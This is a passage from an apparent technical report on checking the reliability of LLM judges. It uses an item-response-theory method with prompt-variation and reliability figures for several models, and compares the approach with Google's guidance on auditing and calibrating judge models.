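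Agreement is still useful for reducing the number of calls. Stopping once the samples agreed used 60% fewer calls, with the same error rate. For panels, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two judges can also agree because both are right, and labels are needed to tell shared accuracy from shared error. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that the reasons for a verdict can change even when the verdict doesn't.

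### Separating consistency from the match with people

A low match with human scores doesn't show whether the judge is erratic or has a steady but different standard. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats a student's answers as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly, and estimates how well each exam question measures it. Here, the outputs take the place of the students and the wordings of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions:

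P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here, θ is the output's estimated quality, β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving at least k, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes outputs above β_k from those below it. With α = 2, an output scores at least k 88% of the time if its quality is one unit above β_k, and 12% of the time if it is one unit below. Each wording has its own α and β_k, but an output's θ is the same for all of them.

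The first phase needs no human labels. The researchers gave each judge the original prompt and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then computed two figures:

- **Prompt variation** is how much the spread of estimated quality among outputs with the same score changes from one wording to another. It should be below 0.10.
- **Reliability** is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from real differences between outputs and not from measurement error. It should be above 0.70.

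The table shows results for four of the seven judges on one criterion, whether a summary is consistent with its source article. A summary with a wrong patient number would fail this criterion.

| Judge | Prompt variation | Reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.91 | passes both |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | too sensitive to wording |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.55 | too much measurement error |
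| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.63 | fails both |

The two failures call for different remedies. Averaging over several prompt wordings might help GPT-4o mini, while the researchers interpret low reliability as a limit of the model itself. But a judge that passes on one criterion may fail on another. For example, GPT-4o's prompt variation was 0.29 when it rated the coherence of the same summaries.

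Only judges that pass the first phase are compared with people in the second. One measure is whether the judge's highest and lowest scores are as far apart in estimated quality as people's are. The other is the distance between the judge's and people's distributions of estimated quality. Neither replaces TPR and TNR, because a distribution doesn't show which output received which estimate. A judge that swapped its ratings of good and bad summaries could match people's distribution and still pass the wrong summaries. The first phase can't detect this either, because a judge can make the same mistake under every wording.

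### How Google's guidance compares

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judge models that Google published in October 2026. The first part is to repeat each call and measure how much the scores vary. The second is to compare the judge with human experts using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The third is to use several judges, either giving each a single criterion or having at least two models grade the same output.

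The second part matches the procedure here, though a developer still needs TPR and TNR alongside kappa. In the third part, Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between models can reveal a decline, but not errors the models share, so a developer still needs to label some of the cases where the judges agree.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers course, recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples, such as 20 bad outputs and 10 good ones, and suggests a target of 85% agreement. With that mix, a judge has to catch at least 16 of the 20 bad outputs to reach the target. The course treats a fail as the positive case, so its "recall" is what this report calls TNR.

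The course then tests the judge on 20 new examples, which guards against a prompt that fits only the examples used to write it. But 20 examples can reveal only a large drop in agreement. If the judge agrees with people on 17 of them, its true agreement could be between about 64% and 95%. The course also recommends bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the labelled set to see how much the result depends on a few cases. Bootstrapping can't show how the judge handles a kind of error that the set doesn't contain.

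Under the course's standard, repeated calls at temperature 0 should always return the same verdict. Some hosted models can't meet that standard, as Yagubyan found with GPT-4.1-mini, so a developer may have to record how often verdicts change and decide what rate is acceptable.

Chrome for Developers tells developers to realign the judge when they update its model or fundamentally change the application. An unchanged judge also needs retesting when the writing model changes, because the new model may make errors that the judge is worse at catching.
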